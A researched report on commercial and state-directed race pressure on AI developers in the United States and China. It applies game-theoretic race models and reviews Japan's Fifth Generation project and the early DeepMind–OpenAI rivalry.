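# Commercial and State-Directed Sources of AI Race Pressure in the United States and China

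## How race pressure reaches AI developers

A small number of companies in the United States and China train the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Such a company, or a unit within a larger company that does this work, is called a frontier lab. It needs a great deal of compute, meaning the chips and data-centre capacity that train and run its models, and it knows that others are attempting the same thing. Race pressure is the expected loss from being overtaken, which pushes a developer to move faster or spend less on safety than it otherwise would. The expected loss is the chance of a loss multiplied by its size, so a probable loss of customers can create as much pressure as an improbable loss of a war. The term covers only haste or savings caused by the risk of being overtaken, so a lab that hurries only because its founders love the work is not under race pressure.

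Observers disagree about whom the developers are racing. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes one passage claiming that the race with China is largely a fiction and that American companies are racing one another. It also quotes an account of journalists' private talks with President Biden's senior officials, who judged every move by whether it would keep China from winning. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the first is mostly about companies and the second is about officials, who can push companies to move faster.

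### The rival and the channel

The dispute conflates the rival a developer fears with the channel through which pressure reaches the developer. The rival may be a domestic firm, a foreign firm or a foreign state. The channel is commercial when pressure comes through customers, investors, staff and rival firms, and state when it comes through government plans, subsidies, contracts, orders or controls. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American lab Anthropic, mentioned both channels when the company listed its shares in November 2026, promising that it would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026).

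Any of the three rivals can press through either channel.

| Feared rival | Through the market | Through the state |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic firm | It takes users, staff or investors | It wins the government contract, or the state fund's money |
| Foreign firm | It sells a comparable model for less | The home government subsidises a domestic answer to it |
| Foreign state | Private investors back a lab as a counterweight to that state | The home government buys or orders faster work to stay ahead |

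Domestic competition can put pressure on AI developers without any government involvement. In December 2025, after Google's Gemini 3 model had won over many users, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red". OpenAI paused work on advertising, shopping tools and health agents so that staff could improve ChatGPT, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s*. A Chinese company can likewise push American labs to cut their prices without either government acting. In 2026, DeepSeek, a lab in Hangzhou, made a 75 per cent discount on its V4 Pro model permanent. This left V4 Pro roughly 11 times cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on input and 35 times cheaper on output, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026).

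Domestic competition helped draw the state into DeepSeek's financing. Competitors had begun to hire away the company's researchers, one of whom left to lead the model team at the electronics maker Xiaomi. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, then opened the company to outside investors so that he could offer employees equity. Within weeks, a national AI investment fund was in talks to lead the round, according to Tech Times' *China's State AI Fund Backs DeepSeek in Up-to-$4 Billion Round* (2026).

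The list of rivals omits the domestic government because a developer does not fear that its own government will overtake it. But a government can pass on its fear of another state. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as proficient as the best humans in every cognitive domain. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites this among several calls for a national race. If such a programme gave contracts to private labs, the government's fear of China would reach them as delivery deadlines, even if the competitor that worried them most was another American company.

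Private investors can share this fear. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also quote the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which called Chinese dominance the greatest single risk of AI. An investor who acts on that belief has a geopolitical motive, to keep a rival state from gaining an advantage, but pursues it through the commercial channel and may also want a return. So neither the channel nor the presence of a foreign rival is enough to identify the motive.

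### A model of the race

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose the view that a state ought to race, model that view as a prisoner's dilemma in which each side gets 3 if neither races, 2 if both do, 4 if it races alone and 0 if it alone holds back. Racing is the better choice whatever the other side does. They then lower the payoff of mutual racing from 2 to 1 to account for catastrophic risks. Racing is still the better reply to a rival that is certain to race, though they say they are unsure whether a state should race in that case. The model leaves out the gap between the two sides, so it cannot help decide which of two rivals exerts more pressure.

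*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which several teams, which may differ in capability, compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on this model, interprets c as the speed that a team's talent, money and other resources would allow if it took no precautions. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety), and the team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

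A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities. Let the leader's safety level be s₁ and its lead in capability Δ. The follower can win only by taking its own safety level below s₁ − Δ. If it goes just below, winning is worth almost exactly s₁ − Δ to it, since that is the probability that its AI succeeds. If it stands aside, the leader succeeds with probability s₁ and the follower values that success at 1 − e, which comes to s₁(1 − e). The follower therefore undercuts the leader whenever

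s₁ − Δ > s₁(1 − e), that is, whenever s₁ > Δ/e.

The leader's payoff from winning is s₁ itself, so it wants the highest safety level that does not provoke the follower:

s₁ = min(1, Δ/e).

This matches the paper's result, in which the leader's safety level is Δ/e if that is below 1, and 1 otherwise. When Δ/e is below 1, the follower's safety level is exactly Δ below the leader's, so the follower would win if the leader became any more careful.

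The enmity in the formula is the follower's toward the leader. Whatever the leader thinks of the follower, it skimps on safety because the follower would rather gamble than lose to it. This is easy to miss because Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity and mention differing enmities only as a possible refinement. Comparing domestic and foreign rivals requires that refinement.

The numbers in this example are illustrative, and nobody has measured enmity on this scale. An American lab leads a domestic rival by 0.1, with an enmity of 0.3 between them, and a Chinese rival by 0.4, with an enmity of 0.9. Enmity is assumed to be mutual within each pair, so the follower's hostility can stand in for the leader's fear. Competition with the domestic rival limits the leader's safety level to 0.1/0.3 = 0.33, and competition with the Chinese rival limits it to 0.4/0.9 = 0.44. The leader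 has to meet the lower limit, set by the closer but less feared rival, so it settles at 0.33, which leaves a two-in-three chance of disaster. At that safety level, the Chinese team could not win even if it dropped every precaution.

If the foreign lead shrinks to 0.2, the foreign ratio falls to 0.22 and becomes the smaller of the two, so the Chinese rival determines the leader's safety level. The switch happens at a foreign lead of 0.3, where both ratios equal 0.33. The race that matters can therefore change without any change in how much the competitors fear one another.

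The same arithmetic applies to restraint, meaning any measure that slows development or release. If the foreign lead is again 0.4 and the two American labs trust each other somewhat more, reducing their enmity from 0.3 to 0.2, the domestic ratio rises to 0.5. The leader's safety level rises only to 0.44, because at that point competition with the foreign rival begins to limit it. A domestic truce is worth having in this example, but it improves safety less than the domestic numbers alone suggest.

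Armstrong and colleagues also conclude that adding competitors or giving them more information can raise the risk of disaster. When enmity is at its maximum of 1 and each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and 0.5, their formulas give a disaster probability of 83 per cent for two teams that know each other's capabilities and 92 per cent for five. The probability is 75 per cent for two teams that know nobody's capability, including their own.

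### What the model leaves out

For this report, the formula's largest omission is how pressure reaches a developer. It uses a single number, e, for everything a team would lose if another team succeeded, whether sales or national security. It can therefore show that a rival constrains a team's choices, but not whether the pressure came from a customer or a ministry.

The teams in the original model also earn nothing until the race ends, so the model misses much of the commercial pressure on developers. *To regulate or not* (2019) adds revenue by modeling a race of many rounds, in which the teams split a fixed market each round in proportion to their speed. If one of two teams skips precautions and moves twice as fast, it takes two-thirds of the market in that round, unless it is caught, in which case it earns nothing. In *AI arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, readers raised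 related objections to the original model. They objected that it has no regulator and that a developer may need some safety just to make a product work.

The worked example also assumes that the player with the better score is certain to win, however small the lead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models countries as players and instead uses a probability of winning that rises smoothly with the lead and depends on how uncertain the technology is. Under that rule, the example's exact thresholds would become gradual, and a rival with a small chance of winning could still exert some pressure.

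Letting developers change course over time makes a bigger difference. Armstrong and colleagues have each team choose once, whereas real labs can pause and start again. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms choose their speed at every moment while safety knowledge advances at its own steady rate. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Fudenberg and Koh ask when the firms will choose pacing, which means deliberately slowing capability growth so that safety work can keep up. Only racing is an equilibrium when the danger is low, and only pacing is when it is high. At intermediate levels of danger both are equilibria, and self-interested firms may race or hold back depending on what each expects of the other. The model is of profit-maximising firms, but Fudenberg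 and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

The two models give opposite results on the effect of knowing a rival's capabilities. In the one-shot model, this knowledge only helps a team work out how far it must skimp on safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of a continuing race, it lets each firm see when the other has stopped pacing itself. They find pacing harder to sustain when a firm can hide its internal capabilities until release, because it can then build a larger lead before its rival responds. Labs revise their plans continually, so Fudenberg and Koh's result is probably the better guide to their behavior.

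In both models, players choose by calculation. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people actually choose. In each round, paired participants chose either Safe development, which moved them one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately but added to their own risk of a setback. The preregistered hypotheses were not supported. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 per cent made no significant difference, and neither did a participant's general attitude to risk. Exploratory analysis of 338 participants found that people chose Unsafe more often after their opponent had done so and when they had fallen behind. The first pattern was robust, but the estimated effect of position was significant in only one of the two fullest regressions. The participants were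 not running companies, and they alone bore the risk they took, but the experiment gives some reason to put more weight on how a developer responds to its rival's last move and less on whether its leaders are reckless by temperament.

The worked example treats commercial and geopolitical rivalry separately, but in practice one may intensify the other. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, includes the suggestion that competitive pressures might worsen geopolitical tensions, or that geopolitical tensions might worsen competitive pressures.

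### Where the money comes from, and what a party-state is

American frontier labs raise most of their money from private investors, some of whom are also their suppliers. In November 2026 Anthropic sold $81.3 billion of shares to the public, with about $2 billion of that going to existing shareholders. Seven technology companies agreed to buy another $26 billion of shares, including $10 billion each by Google, which rents out cloud computing, and the chipmaker Nvidia. Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026) reports that the shares sold to these seven companies generally carry no vote.

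Private and state money mix more openly in China than in the United States. DeepSeek took outside capital for the first time in 2026, raising more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion), with the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL among the biggest outside backers. State capital supplied 2 per cent of that round and about 27 per cent of the next, which raised 105.5 billion yuan in October, according to Eastmoney's *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (2026). The Decoder reports that the state's AI fund was the only outside investor to keep voting rights in the first round, so the state had more influence than its share of the money suggests.

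China is also a party-state, in which a single ruling party directs the government, courts and regulators. The Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* explains that the Communist Party leaves administration to the government, but the Party leader at every level outranks the government counterpart. An American company can challenge an agency before a court that does not answer to the president, while any court available to a Chinese company is under the Party's direction. Party control does not make every Chinese developer an arm of the state. Chinese developers also compete as firms do elsewhere, including by hiring away one another's researchers.

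### Two questions, and what would answer them

What people say about their motives is weak evidence of whether the pressure was mainly commercial or geopolitical. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how policymakers and industry leaders invoke an arms race to resist regulation, so a company has a reason to mention China whether or not it is worried about China. What companies do is better evidence because it is harder to fake.

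If firms bring forward releases or cut prices before any government has acted, that suggests commercial pressure, whereas firms changing course after government plans, contracts or orders suggests geopolitical pressure. Timing alone favours the commercial explanation, because a company can change its plans in a week and a legislature cannot, so it also matters whom the developer is reacting to. A lab is behaving commercially if it responds to its nearest competitor, whatever that competitor's nationality, but not if it passes over a closer domestic rival to match a foreign state's programme.

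A developer's funding also helps show which kind of pressure it faces. Private investment made for a return suggests commercial pressure, while public spending on capabilities that no customer has asked for suggests geopolitical pressure. State funds that invest for profit fall between the two, and for these the terms of the investment, especially voting rights, are more informative than the amount.

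Cases in which profit and national advantage conflict are the most informative, because only then would the two motives lead a firm to act differently. For example, a firm might be able to profit by selling to the rival country. If it sells, or lobbies for permission to sell, its profit motive was stronger. If it gives up the sale without being asked, that is good evidence that the firm itself has a geopolitical motive. If it gives up the sale only because the government orders it to, the geopolitical motive is the government's, and the firm's own motive may still be commercial.

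Evidence that someone could restrain the race would be a delayed release or a halted training run, together with a person or body with the power to cause it. A measure that decides who owns, buys or exports the technology counts only if it also slows the work. How long the measure lasted after a rival declined to follow also matters. A pledge that lapses at the next competing launch is evidence that nobody could restrain the race, whatever its signatories intended.

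## Japan's Fifth Generation Computer project and the Western response, 1982 to 1995

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) began a ten-year project to build computers that could reason. It called them "fifth generation" because they would follow machines made from vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and very-large-scale integrated (VLSI) chips. MITI expected Japan's computer makers to share the cost, but they felt little pressure to join the race and declined. Governments and companies in the United States and Europe took the project very seriously and spent several times its budget on programmes of their own.

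### How the machines were meant to reason

MITI's new research centre in Tokyo, the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT), planned a machine in which about a thousand processors would work at once to draw conclusions from a store of facts. Conventional computers of the time carried out their instructions one after another. ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* describes logical inference from stored facts as the core function of future computing. ICOT chose logic programming for the machine's software.

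In logic programming, the programmer writes down facts and rules, and the computer works out what follows from them. Three lines in Prolog, the best-known logic language, are enough to show this:

```
parent(hana, ken).
parent(ken, yui).
grandparent(X, Z) :- parent(X, Y), parent(Y, Z).
```

The first two lines state that Hana is Ken's parent and that Ken is Yui's parent. The last line is a rule: X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y and Y is a parent of Z. If a user asks for Yui's grandparent, the computer sets Z to Yui and looks for an X and a Y that meet both conditions. It finds Hana for X and Ken for Y, although the programmer never stated that Hana was a grandparent or specified how to search. Each use of a fact or rule is roughly one logical inference, and ICOT measured its machines' speed in inferences per second.

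A large database offers many candidate values for a variable, and separate processors could test them simultaneously. Prolog was designed to try one possibility at a time and go back for another if the first fails. ICOT therefore developed a parallel language, KL1, in which the computer commits to one rule as soon as that rule's opening conditions hold, and drops the alternatives. The processors no longer had to keep track of every abandoned path, but programmers lost Prolog's automatic search and had to write their own.

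### Money, staff and results

MITI had asked for about twice the budget it got, assuming that firms would contribute, but the government paid for everything. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the total at 54.15 billion yen, or about $417 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers. Eight electronics companies, including Fujitsu, Hitachi and NEC, lent researchers at the government's expense. Only Mitsubishi Electric, which had agreed to build the hardware, showed much enthusiasm.

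The companies had reason to be lukewarm about the project. In most earlier projects, MITI had divided the work among companies, so a firm could use public money in its own laboratory for research it already wanted to do. ICOT instead had most of its researchers work full time in shared laboratories toward shared targets. A firm that joined gave up good engineers for several years and gained no head start on its competitors.

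The work had three stages. By the end of 1984, ICOT had a workstation that ran logic programs on one processor. Between 1985 and 1988, its researchers linked these workstations to learn how to divide computing work among them. ICOT planned to have the full parallel machines by 1991, but in 1989 the hardware was one or two years late. In 1992, it presented a working prototype with about 1,000 processors in total, an operating system and some 20 parallel applications. One application used the penal code and past cases to predict the possible judgments in a new case.

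A 1993 evaluation co-written by Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist, found that the system ran at about 150 million inferences per second, within the planned range. Uchida (1994), in *General Report of the FGCS Folow-on Project*, reports that the budget fell from 7.2 billion yen in fiscal year 1991 to 1.3 billion yen two years later. Over the same period, staffing fell from 90 researchers at ICOT and 500 people in affiliated companies to 40 researchers and 50 company staff. Those who remained moved the software to ordinary computers during the follow-on project, which ran from April 1993 to March 1995, after which ICOT was to close.

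### Why it missed its aims

ICOT met its speed target, but its choice of architecture did much to limit adoption. All of ICOT's major software ran only on its own parallel machines, which Uchida concedes was an obstacle to anyone else using it. A customer would have had to buy an unfamiliar computer and retrain its programmers in an unfamiliar language.

Ordinary processors were also catching up. In 1993 ICOT released a version of KL1 for standard Unix machines, and it reached 3.7 million inferences per second on a single workstation from the American company DEC. ICOT's prototype, which had a thousand processors, averaged about 0.15 million per processor. By that measure, one commercial processor did the work of about 25 of ICOT's, and 40 workstations would have matched the whole prototype if they could have shared the work perfectly, which they could not. The ratio is also rough because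 inference rates vary with the test program. DEC could spread the cost of a faster chip over thousands of buyers, whereas ICOT had to design hardware for almost no buyers.

A high-level committee that MITI appointed to assess the project thought well of it academically, but concluded that the results were too far from the market for computer companies to sell within a few years. Feigenbaum also found applications only in demonstration form, and reported that this and the reliance on Prolog had disenchanted the manufacturers. Japanese firms did want AI, provided it fitted into their existing operations. In 1994 Feigenbaum told a scientific meeting how the company Sekisui was using an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules. Sekisui estimated that the system saved it about $8 million a year, according to the Stanford University News Service.

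American experts who reviewed the project for the National Science Foundation in 1987 praised its software engineering but worried that ICOT had tied itself to logic programming and was neglecting other approaches. These included neural networks, which underlie today's leading AI models, though Japanese companies did pursue them in their own laboratories.

The firms lent staff to ICOT but kept their strategy in-house. Researchers normally returned to their employers within a few years, and each then had to persuade a business division to take an interest. Many Japanese laboratories owned ICOT workstations by 1989, but few researchers outside the project seemed to use them.

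### The defenders' case

In *Japan's technology policy*, Nakamura and Shibuya (1996) reply that critics have judged the project by the wrong standard. In their view, industrial competitiveness was never the goal, and the government was paying for basic research that would benefit other countries too. What Shapiro (1992), a computer scientist, had written about the project's aims ten years earlier gives this view some support. He expected the project to raise Japan's prestige and refute the accusation that the country only exploited knowledge from abroad. But he also listed systems suited to the major computer applications of the 1990s, and MITI had counted on companies to pay, so it is too strong to say that competitiveness was never a goal.

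MITI seems to have paid for a machine without customers at least partly because it wanted prestige, a motive distinct from both commercial gain and fear of a rival state.

The project's defenders have a stronger case on the science. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, praised the enormous gains from parallel processing and the use of logic as a single framework for hardware and software. ICOT's theorem-proving program ran faster almost in proportion to the number of processors, which is hard to achieve when a search branches unpredictably. It also settled some open problems in algebra. Uchida, who wrote for ICOT and had reason to stress its successes, adds that about 30 researchers from the project moved to major universities, which is a lasting result. He also reports that people in 45 countries downloaded ICOT's free software, though this is weak evidence that they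 used it.

In *Research Consortia as a Vehicle for Basic Research*, Odagiri (1997) considers the spread of knowledge to be the Fifth Generation project's most important benefit. Japanese researchers seldom changed employers, so a temporary institute with borrowed staff let them learn from competitors' engineers. Odagiri still doubts that the project can be a model for others.

### The chip project that worked

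Foreigners feared ICOT because of MITI's recent VLSI project, in which the ministry and five computer makers (Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba) worked on methods of making VLSI chips from 1976 to 1980. *VLSI Revisited* (Sigurdson, 2004) explains that the project was meant to match IBM's next computers. A senior member of NTT, the Japanese telephone company, had visited IBM in 1975 and seen what he took to be a one-megabit memory chip for those computers.

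MITI's successor, the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), puts the cost of the VLSI project at about 73 billion yen, of which the government paid 29 billion. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *The Man Behind the Scenes of the VSLI Project* gives nearly the same figures, while Sigurdson says the state and the companies each paid 30 billion. METI reports that Japan's share of the world chip market rose from 28 per cent in 1975 to 52 per cent in 1988.

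It is unclear how much of that rise the project caused. Sigurdson also credits the companies' quality control and their ability to finance chip factories from other businesses. He reports that some company insiders think the project helped only the equipment makers and neglected microprocessors. The planners also got a central technical forecast wrong. They expected manufacturers to need electron beams to draw finer circuits in the 1980s, but the existing optical method kept improving.

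The mistake did little harm, because the five companies already sold computers and memory chips and could immediately use any improvement in manufacturing. ICOT's improvements were of little use to a firm unless its customers changed how they computed. The chip makers had also put up half the money or more, so their managers had a reason to want results. They were practical about tools as well. By one estimate that Sigurdson cites, between a quarter and a third of the funds went to equipment from the United States, whereas ICOT designed its own processors, language and operating system.

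The chip makers also had a clear goal, because IBM had already shown what a better computer looked like. Ray (1993), in *Government-Sponsored Collaborative Research to Promote Information Technology*, argues that when Japan caught up with the West, its officials and firms lost the "technological signposts" that had helped them agree on earlier projects. Nobody had shown the Fifth Generation project what a reasoning computer looked like or who would buy one.

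The companies saw VLSI as a commercial race against IBM. The government did too, but Sigurdson notes that Japanese policy also treated computers as important to national security in a broad sense. Both motives required the same chip, which may be why the project did not break up.

### The reaction abroad

When Japan announced the Fifth Generation project in 1981, Western observers assumed that the VLSI method would now work for advanced research. Ray cites a count of some 20 national programmes that followed, and governments used the Japanese plan to justify intervening more in their own computer industries. In 1983 Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck predicted in *The Fifth Generation* that Japan would largely succeed, and warned that the United States would fall behind in computing unless it made a similarly coherent effort.

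The largest American effort came from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research funder. According to *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), DARPA's programme of the same name spent an extra $1 billion on computer research between 1983 and 1993, aiming to create machine intelligence. That is more than twice what Japan spent on the Fifth Generation project, which had helped to provoke the American programme. DARPA commissioned the book but later withdrew its funding, so the book is not an official defence of the programme.

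Japan was only part of the reason for the programme. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, thought that chips, computer designs and AI software were ready to advance together. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, tied the idea to President Reagan's military build-up and to worries in Congress about Japanese competition. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* recounts that Cooper also promised specific uses, which Kahn considered something of a fool's errand. The Air Force was to get an electronic assistant for pilots, the Navy software for managing battles and the Army robotic vehicles, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology*. Cooper might have found money for these projects without Japan, though probably not as easily.

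In a paper written soon after the programme began and posted online by the Nautilus Institute (2012), Carl Miller reports near-unanimous agreement that American dominance in computing was a matter of national security. He also suggests that the Japanese "may have done a great service" by drawing attention to the need for faster progress. Foreign competition helped people who already wanted a larger research budget argue for one.

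Strategic Computing never produced machine intelligence, and the defence publication War on the Rocks refers to its "eventual collapse". Roland and Shiman, however, write that DARPA's managers dropped the weak parts, kept the strong ones and carried on under the name of high-performance computing. The managers could do this because DARPA had supported several kinds of machine and software, whereas ICOT had no alternative to logic programming.

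American companies responded separately. In 1983 a group of them founded the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a joint research company in Austin, Texas. By 1989 MCC had about 400 staff and spent $70 million a year, nearly double ICOT's average annual spending. Its member companies did not always send their best people, and in 1988 they supplied only about 30 per cent of its researchers. Members also chose which projects to fund and could license only the results they had paid for, so even closely related projects shared little.

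Joint research of this kind was legally risky in the United States before a 1984 law eased the antitrust rules for it. MCC was already operating by then, so the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan overstates the restriction when it says that antitrust law prohibited joint development between companies. Ray credits private ventures with helping to secure the new law. More private consortia followed, and then some with federal money. The reform let competitors cooperate to move faster, so it does not settle whether AI labs today may cooperate to slow down.

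A British delegation went to Tokyo in October 1981 to explore collaboration with Japan, but the government instead set up the five-year Alvey programme, in which about 2,000 researchers from companies and universities worked on some 200 projects. Ray and the other official evaluators found that the programme had met research targets and built lasting links between industry and universities, but that British firms had lost market share while it ran and major ones had come under full or partial foreign ownership. Fujitsu, for example, took control of the computer maker ICL.

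The European Community's programme, ESPRIT, began in 1984 and supported more than 200 projects. Published estimates of its cost range from $1.5 billion to $5.6 billion, probably because they cover different periods. Its software projects included a common set of programming tools that Bull, Siemens, Olivetti and other manufacturers adopted. In *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, Treleaven thinks the main effect of the Japanese project abroad was on how governments organised research. He writes that before the Japanese project, European companies and universities had very little contact, even within one country. A later European chip programme, JESSI, built on ESPRIT's networks and had a budget of $2.4 billion after cuts. Sigurdson reports that Europe's share of the world chip market nevertheless fell in the first half of the 1990s.

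### What the case can support

A state-directed race does not require a party-state. Japan was a democracy, and its government chose a technical goal, funded all of the work and recruited staff from competing firms. MITI could not make the companies build their products around the results, though a ministry with more coercive power might have tried.

DARPA, MCC, Alvey and ESPRIT all had programmes under way by the end of 1984, when ICOT had little more than a single-processor workstation. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader takes fewer precautions when its lead shrinks. Western governments and firms were reacting because they expected to lose their lead, judging by a published plan and MITI's earlier record. Ray concludes that the West overestimated Japanese collaborative research in the early 1980s as badly as it had underestimated it before. Most of the fear was commercial,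 about markets for computers and chips. In the United States, it also led to defence funding for research, which had a geopolitical motive as well.

The funders of the state programmes could also end them, as the steep fall in ICOT's budget shows. Foreign pressure had some effect too: American trade officials attacked the VLSI project as unfair support for private companies, and Sigurdson lists their complaints among the reasons MITI never ran a planned second stage. But the chip makers kept gaining market share for years without it. Stopping a public programme slows an industry only if the industry depends on that programme. Nobody in these cases was trying to slow the technology for safety reasons.

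The Fifth Generation's failure does not prove that state-backed AI fails, or that China's will, although some people cite it as proof. The same Japanese ministry had just done well with chips, and Chinese state support has since accompanied success in electric vehicles and solar panels. Chinese chip subsidies have also been larger relative to sales. METI estimates that subsidies to the five VLSI companies came to at most 0.3 to 0.5 per cent of their sales, against 1.3 to 4.1 per cent for Chinese chip companies between 2009 and 2017, before counting state investment funds. Larger subsidies can also fund larger mistakes. The particular reasons for ICOT's failure are a better basis for comparison. It built special hardware that no customer wanted, and its member companies had nothing at risk in the outcome. Neither reason obviously applies to Chinese AI developers, which already sell models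 to the public and compete with one another for users.

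## DeepMind and OpenAI: how rivalry between labs began, 2010 to 2023

The race among the leading American labs began without government planning, when a few people came to distrust DeepMind, the first company that had set out to build AGI. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in January 2014 for about £400 million, according to press reports. The founders asked Google to set up an ethics board and to keep their technology out of military use, so they too worried about who would control it.

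Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, had invested in DeepMind before the sale. Sixteen months after the sale, he was discussing a competing lab with Sam Altman, who then headed the start-up investor Y Combinator.

### The case for a second lab

*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects their correspondence, which became public through a lawsuit Musk later brought and through OpenAI's published replies to him. On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". In that case, he wrote, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" under a nonprofit, with pay for its researchers comparable to that of start-up employees if it worked.

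This argument depends on its first premise, that nobody can stop AI. If that is true, people can only influence who builds it, and starting a competing lab looks like a precaution. Altman promised to support all regulation, but a month later he advised delaying a planned letter on regulation until the lab was under way.

The founders feared that one company or one man would control AGI. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of what he called its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He thought DeepMind had perhaps more than a 10 per cent chance of succeeding within two or three years, and added that it is better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. The emails offer little evidence that Hassabis wanted that kind of control.

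In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, Musk's dread of a DeepMind victory counts as high enmity, and the entry of a new team with such enmity leads the front-runner to take fewer precautions. OpenAI's founders could answer that the model treats only accidents as disasters and omits the outcome they feared most, a working AGI controlled by a single company.

In January 2016, a correspondent whose name is redacted warned Musk that giving AI away might increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the lab should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He thought sharing everything was right for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment. Musk agreed with Sutskever in a one-word reply.

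### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI launched in December 2015 as a nonprofit with no obligation to generate financial returns. Three weeks earlier, Altman had told Musk that the bylaws would require board consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity. Musk insisted on announcing $1 billion in funding because the $100 million first planned would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. OpenAI later said the nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors (Fortune, 2024).

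In the best-known promise, published in its 2018 charter, OpenAI committed to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. OpenAI would work out the details in case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project succeeds within two years. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, had explained the reasoning in an email that January, writing that it does not matter who wins if everyone dies.

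In principle, OpenAI's promise to help a value-aligned rival that comes close to winning directly addresses race pressure, since a developer that intends to help the winner loses little by being overtaken. But OpenAI alone decides whether a rival is value-aligned and how close it is, so the clause would have worked best between labs that already trusted each other. The founders had created OpenAI because they did not trust DeepMind, which made DeepMind the rival least likely to qualify, even though it was the most likely to come close.

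OpenAI repeated the promise in February 2023, in *Planning for AGI and Beyond*. The news site index.vn reports that the principles OpenAI issued in April 2026 omit the promise, although the charter is still online.

### From distrust to products

OpenAI was competing with DeepMind for staff before it had done any research. On launch day, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers". The next day, OpenAI raised the founding researchers' salaries from $175,000 to $275,000 and asked them to promise to ignore other offers.

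OpenAI then needed far more compute. In June 2017 Sutskever explained to Musk why a small lab could no longer keep up. Large clusters had once let companies run many experiments at once but not run bigger ones quickly, so universities could still compete. Engineers had since learned to spread one experiment over hundreds of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train most AI models. He estimated that the smallest competitive cluster had become 10 to 100 times larger. OpenAI had 600 GPUs, and he estimated that Google Brain, a research group inside Google, had about 100,000. He asked for 5,000, which would cost up to $12 million to buy and $5 million to $6 million a year to run.

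Even that would have given OpenAI a twentieth of Google Brain's supply, and donations were unlikely to close the gap. In September 2017 Altman saw a definite path to only tens of millions of dollars in donations, though Brockman and Sutskever hoped for hundreds of millions. Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Tesla, put DeepMind's 2016 operating expenses at about $250 million, excluding compute. Brockman reported in January 2018 that wealthy people had some appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing. According to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, Altman also considered raising money by selling a cryptocurrency. The idea troubled some safety staff, and Musk refused to support it.

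When OpenAI's founders discussed creating a for-profit company, they began to worry that one of them would gain the kind of control over AGI that OpenAI was meant to prevent. Musk wanted more than half of the equity and initial control of the new company. Brockman and Sutskever wrote to him in September 2017 that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and that his terms would let him become the dictator. They also told Altman in that message that they did not understand why he wanted so badly to be chief executive. Musk answered within minutes that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay. He later endorsed Karpathy's suggestion that Tesla should pay for the lab, and left the board in February 2018. That December he told the others that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

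OpenAI's solution was a "capped-profit" company, which it announced in March 2019. The nonprofit's board controlled a new partnership, OpenAI LP, that could sell stakes to investors and give them to employees. Only a minority of directors could hold a stake, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, so a $10 million investment could return up to $1 billion. Any return above the cap belonged to the nonprofit.

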